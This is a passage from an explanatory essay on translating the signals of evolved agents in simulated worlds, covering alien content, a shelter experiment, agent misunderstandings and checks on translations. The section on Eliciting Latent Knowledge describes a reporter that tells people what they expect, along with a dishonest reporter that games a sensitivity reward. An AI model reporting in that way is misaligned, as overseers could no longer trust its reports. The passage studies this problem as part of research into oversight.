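Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, are less sure that translation always succeeds. An interpreter might recognise that a system was sorting objects intelligently but find no human category that matched its groupings. A system might also lack the beliefs and desires that Davidson's method relies on.

They distinguish two ways a system could be alien. One is to have alien content, which means that its states or signals mean something no human expression means. Suppose people in some community are dying younger, and an AI system searches medical records, weather data and traffic reports for the reason. It might find a factor that connects certain patients, a flock of migrating birds and a spell of high pressure, but doesn't fit any category we have, such as disease or violence.

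Metasemantics is the study of what makes a word or state mean what it does. According to one theory, the name "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle because a chain of earlier uses leads back to him. Other theories appeal to speakers' intentions, a community's conventions or biological function. A system has an alien metasemantics if facts of some quite different kind give its states their meanings. Those states could still have familiar content. One might simply mean "water", even though no intention or convention gave it that meaning.

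Not every alien account of meaning is believable. Cappelen and Dever imagine someone who claims that a pet rock is saying that it's snowing because, for rocks, having quartz crystals in the upper left corner means that it's snowing. The crystals stay the same whether or not it snows, so they cannot explain why the supposed statement would be true in one case and false in the other. A believable account has to show how the facts it relies on could do what meaning does, such as help explain why a statement is true or false.

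The right translation can depend on which account of meaning is used. When a male jewel beetle mounts a beer bottle, its internal state might mean "something big, brown, shiny and dimpled" if meaning depends on causes, since that is what triggers the state, and the beetle has made no error. If meaning depends on biological function, the state means "female", because mating with females kept the response in the population, and the beetle is mistaken. More recordings of beetles wouldn't show which translation is right, because the two accounts don't differ on when the state occurs or what it leads to.

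Anyone who checks a translation should therefore say which account they are using. The designers of a simulated world can apply the account based on function more rigorously than a biologist can, because they can save an agent's whole family tree and look up which encounters led to offspring.

Cappelen and Dever think communication would still be possible despite all this, and suggest two ways to achieve it. One is bridging, in which people use the human content closest to the alien one. They point out that "ouch" expresses pain without describing anything, while "I am in pain" is a description. A listener who treats "ouch" as that description is slightly wrong but will usually respond sensibly. A bridge can also be partial, as when a verbal description leaves out much of what a painting shows.

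The other way is integration, in which people acquire the alien concept themselves. Defining "gloobish" as "whatever the machine detects when its red light flashes" isn't enough, because someone could learn that definition without knowing what gloobish things are like. The word "gavo", for whatever the one-bit controller approaches, has the same weakness at first, but becomes more useful once a person can pick out gavos without looking at the controller. But for "gloobish" to share the machine's meaning, people would need to know what gives the machine's states their meanings, which Cappelen and Dever acknowledge may be hard to find out.

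Cappelen and Dever describe much of their work as exploratory. One of their reasons for hoping we can understand AI systems is that people build them to do useful things, such as telling malignant tumours from benign ones, so the systems have familiar abilities at their core. That reason doesn't carry over to the Beach agents, because nobody evolved them to be useful. But Cappelen and Dever are also fairly optimistic about understanding a lion that could talk, because lions resemble us in many ways that matter. They doubt that AI systems have appetites or direct control of a body. A Beach agent moves around, runs short of water and dies, so in this respect it is more like the lion than a tumour classifier is.

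### The shelter test

Suppose an agent in the four-object world sends the signal "zu" beside fruit and water and is silent beside thorn bushes and rocks. It approaches fruit and water and avoids the rest. The translations "approach this" and "fruit or water here" both fit this behavior. Belief matching cannot distinguish them either, because in this world a listener would conclude from either phrase that the object is fruit or water.

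To tell them apart, the designers need something else worth approaching. They could add a shelter that gives an agent 3 points, the same as fruit. It should have room for several agents, because otherwise an agent might keep quiet to avoid attracting others.

| What the agent does at a shelter | Evidence against | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Approaches and sends "zu" | "Fruit or water here" | "Approach this", "something good here", or the agent has mistaken the shelter for fruit |
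| Approaches without a signal | "Approach this" | "Fruit or water here", "something to eat or drink here" |
| Sends "zu" but stays away | "Fruit or water here", unless it has made a mistake | An instruction meant only for others, or a response to some feature of the shelter |
| Does neither | Neither translation | The agent may not have found out that shelters are worth approaching |

The result depends on why the agent approaches the shelter. An agent that can't learn, such as one in the Beach world, can't discover what a new object is worth, so it will respond to whatever the shelter resembles. If the shelter smells like fruit, the agent will probably approach it and send "zu", which shows only that it sorts things by smell. The designers could check for this by building one shelter that smells like fruit and another that looks and smells like a rock.

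The test is more informative with an agent that can learn. If the agent visits the rock-like shelter by chance, benefits and starts going back, the designers can see whether it now sends "zu" there. If it does, resemblance to fruit could no longer explain the signal.

Another option is to let the population keep evolving with shelters present. If all five objects are equally common, an agent that approaches only fruit and water earns (3 + 3) / 5 = 1.2 on average, while one that also approaches shelters earns (3 + 3 + 3) / 5 = 1.8, so selection would strongly favour approaching shelters. Listeners should respond to a shelter as they do to fruit, so the descendants could easily come to use "zu" for all three. But this would show what is useful to the descendants rather than what "zu" meant to their ancestors. Quine would say that the meaning has changed if a speaker starts to answer differently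 in the same situation.

Suppose an agent that has learned about the rock-like shelter sends "zu" there, which would be the clearest result. "Fruit or water here" would then be a poor translation. But "zu" could still be a description, because "something worth approaching is here" fits just as well as the command "approach this".

To tell whether "zu" works as information or a command, the designers could look for a listener that would use the same fact differently, such as one that has just eaten and drunk and has no reason to go to a fruit at once. If it stays where it is when it hears "zu" but goes to the fruit's location later, when it is hungry, it has used the signal as information. If it sets off immediately whatever its condition, the signal works more like a command.

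If every agent in the population responds to "zu" immediately and remembers nothing, there may be no fact about whether "zu" is a command or a description. People could still treat it as a description, as they do with "ouch", and they would rarely go wrong.

### Success without understanding

A simpler way to judge a translation might be to see whether people and agents who rely on it succeed together. Kondylidis and colleagues tested the assumption that such success means the translation is right, using agents in separate rooms that shared only a signal and a reward.

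Each experiment was run 1,000 times, with two possible states of the room and two possible actions. After 10,000 rounds, the rules for who could interact with whom changed, and the run continued for another 10,000. The experiments also measured how often the sender's intent was met, meaning that the sender would have chosen the same action as the receiver if it had heard its own signal.

| Agents at first | Average reward before the change | Intent met before the change | The change | Average reward at the end |
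|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.00 | 49% | A third agent joins | 0.80 |
| Three, all interacting | 0.99 | 98% | A fourth agent joins | 0.99 |
| Three, with two kept apart | 0.99 | 50% | Those two can interact | 0.71 |

The highest possible reward was 1, so before the change nobody could have told from the rewards which populations shared a code. The 49% for two agents is an average of very different runs. The sender's intent was almost always met in about 40% of them and almost never met in another 40%. Four agents in two separate groups developed the same problem, so having more agents did not help by itself.

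These misunderstandings can also mislead an agent about its surroundings. An agent that assumes its partner uses the signals as it does can draw the wrong conclusion about which action works in which state. A person who worked well with an evolved agent could likewise form false beliefs about the agent's world.

In a simulation, researchers can check whether an agent uses the same code for sending and receiving by playing its own signals back to it. If it doesn't respond as the translation predicts, one dictionary cannot cover both directions. This would not prove the translation wrong, since the agents in the fruit-and-tools game used one code for sending and another for receiving.

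Kondylidis and colleagues suggest detecting misunderstandings by using a team of three agents that all interact. By the same logic, a second person should help someone learning to communicate with a single agent to detect misunderstandings, provided the two people also use the code with each other.

### A reporter that says what people expect

People could instead train a reporter, a network that reads an agent's internal states and answers questions about them in English. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains how such a reporter could answer correctly throughout training and still mislead people later.

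"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a building called the SmartVault. The system's predictor takes camera footage and a planned sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People choose plans whose predicted footage looks good, but some plans would produce good footage by swapping the diamond for a fake or tampering with the camera. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the swap or tampering. The problem is how to extract this knowledge from the predictor.

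The designers add a reporter that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on simple cases in which people are sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well:

- A direct translator converts the predictor's state into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at each point in space, for example, the direct translator finds the point where the diamond is and checks whether it is inside the building.
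- A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the footage, and gives that as its answer.

The two disagree only when the footage would fool people. The training data contains no such cases, because nobody could have labelled them correctly. If people mislabel a few cases, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces their mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues consider several remedies and conclude that none works in the worst case. For example, one person could operate the vault and try to fool the others, then label what really happened. A reporter that copied an ordinary observer would fail on these cases. But a reporter could pass by simulating a more thorough observer, who checks for every trick that a person might think of. That reporter would then fail when the AI used a trick that no person would think of.

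Other researchers proposed rewarding reporters whose answers are more sensitive to changes in the predictor's state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how a dishonest reporter could also earn this reward. It could use the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that the footage allows. Its answers would then vary with the state without reporting what the state represents.

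The designers of a simulated world can label cases that would fool a human observer, because their simulator records what is really there. But the record doesn't label what the agent represents, so a reporter trained on it may describe the world instead of the agent.

Like a probe, such a reporter can also pick up information that the agent never uses. Suppose some pools contain poison with a faint smell that the agent's sensors register but that doesn't affect its behaviour. The reporter could correctly answer "poison" at those pools, even though the agent treats them as water. To catch this, the designers need to test the reporter in cases where the agent acts on a mistake, and judge its answers by what the agent does next.

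The full SmartVault problem arises when a system has worked out something people don't know. A Beach agent predicts nothing, so it has no hidden conclusions for a reporter to reveal. The problem would become serious if evolution produced agents that planned ahead using their own models of the world.

### What each check can rule out

The usual ways of checking a translation fail in different circumstances:

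| Check | What it can rule out | How a wrong translation can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting behaviour in new situations | Translations that fit only the recorded cases | It makes the same predictions as the right one |
| Changing an internal state or signal | Translations based on information the agent never uses | The change has the same effect under several translations |
| Translating back again | Translations that lose or merge distinctions | It swaps meanings consistently in both directions |
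| Scoring without a reference text | Absurd or contradictory translations | It is plausible but false |

Prediction is a weak check if the new situations are too similar to the old ones. The fruit-and-water controller always approaches fruit but approaches water only when the agent is thirsty, which is half the time. Someone who translates its active state as "fruit or water here" will be wrong only at pools when the agent isn't thirsty. With four equally common objects, that is one encounter in eight, so the translation predicts 87.5% of the agent's choices, compared with 62.5% for predicting "avoid" every time. But at pools it is wrong half the time. A tester should therefore look for situations in which rival translations give different predictions, as in the shelter test.

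Changing an internal state shows whether the agent uses it. A researcher could switch the one-bit controller to its "approach" state while the agent stood near a rock. If the agent walked to the rock, that would show that the state causes the approach rather than just occurring alongside it. The test wouldn't show whether the state means "approach this" or "fruit or water here", because an agent that took the rock for fruit would also walk to it. In a world like Beach, where consuming each resource is a separate action, the researcher could also watch what the agent did on arrival. An agent that tried to drink from the rock would be treating it as water. These experiments can mislead if they push a network into a state that never occurs in its normal life, because its response may not show much about how it usually works.

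Researchers can do similar experiments with signals by playing "zu" to a listener when nothing is nearby. Julie Elie similarly tested her interpretation of zebra finch calls on the birds.

Back-translation, which Levy and colleagues used in training, means translating from one language to the other and back. It doesn't detect a consistent swap of meanings. If a code has one signal for each of the four objects, all 24 ways of pairing the signals with English words return every word unchanged, but only one pairing is right. Back-translation would detect a dictionary that gave fruit and water the same signal, since "fruit" might come back as "water".

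An invented world has no human captions to score translations against, so a researcher might ask a language model how plausible each translation is, as in the theory of Goldwasser and colleagues. Like the principle of charity, this check assumes that speakers mostly say sensible things. Quine also distrusted translations that attribute strange beliefs to people, and wrote that "for translation theory, banal messages are the breath of life." But a model that learned about Earth may give low scores to remarks that are ordinary in the agents' world, which is also a weakness of the prior in Goldwasser and colleagues' theory.

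The checks are more convincing together. A dictionary that swaps "fruit" and "thorn bush" will pass back-translation, but it will make wrong predictions as soon as the agent avoids what the dictionary calls fruit. If a reporter were scored only against the simulator's record, the agent could appear to recognise the poison in the pools, but changing the smell would not change what the agent did.

Researchers should also run every check on a translation known to be wrong, such as one with the signals shuffled. If the wrong translation passes too, passing that check is not evidence that a translation is right. Two translations of the same signal, such as "rabbit" and "rabbit stage", may still both pass every check that anyone can devise. Either one would then work for predicting the agent or sending it a message.
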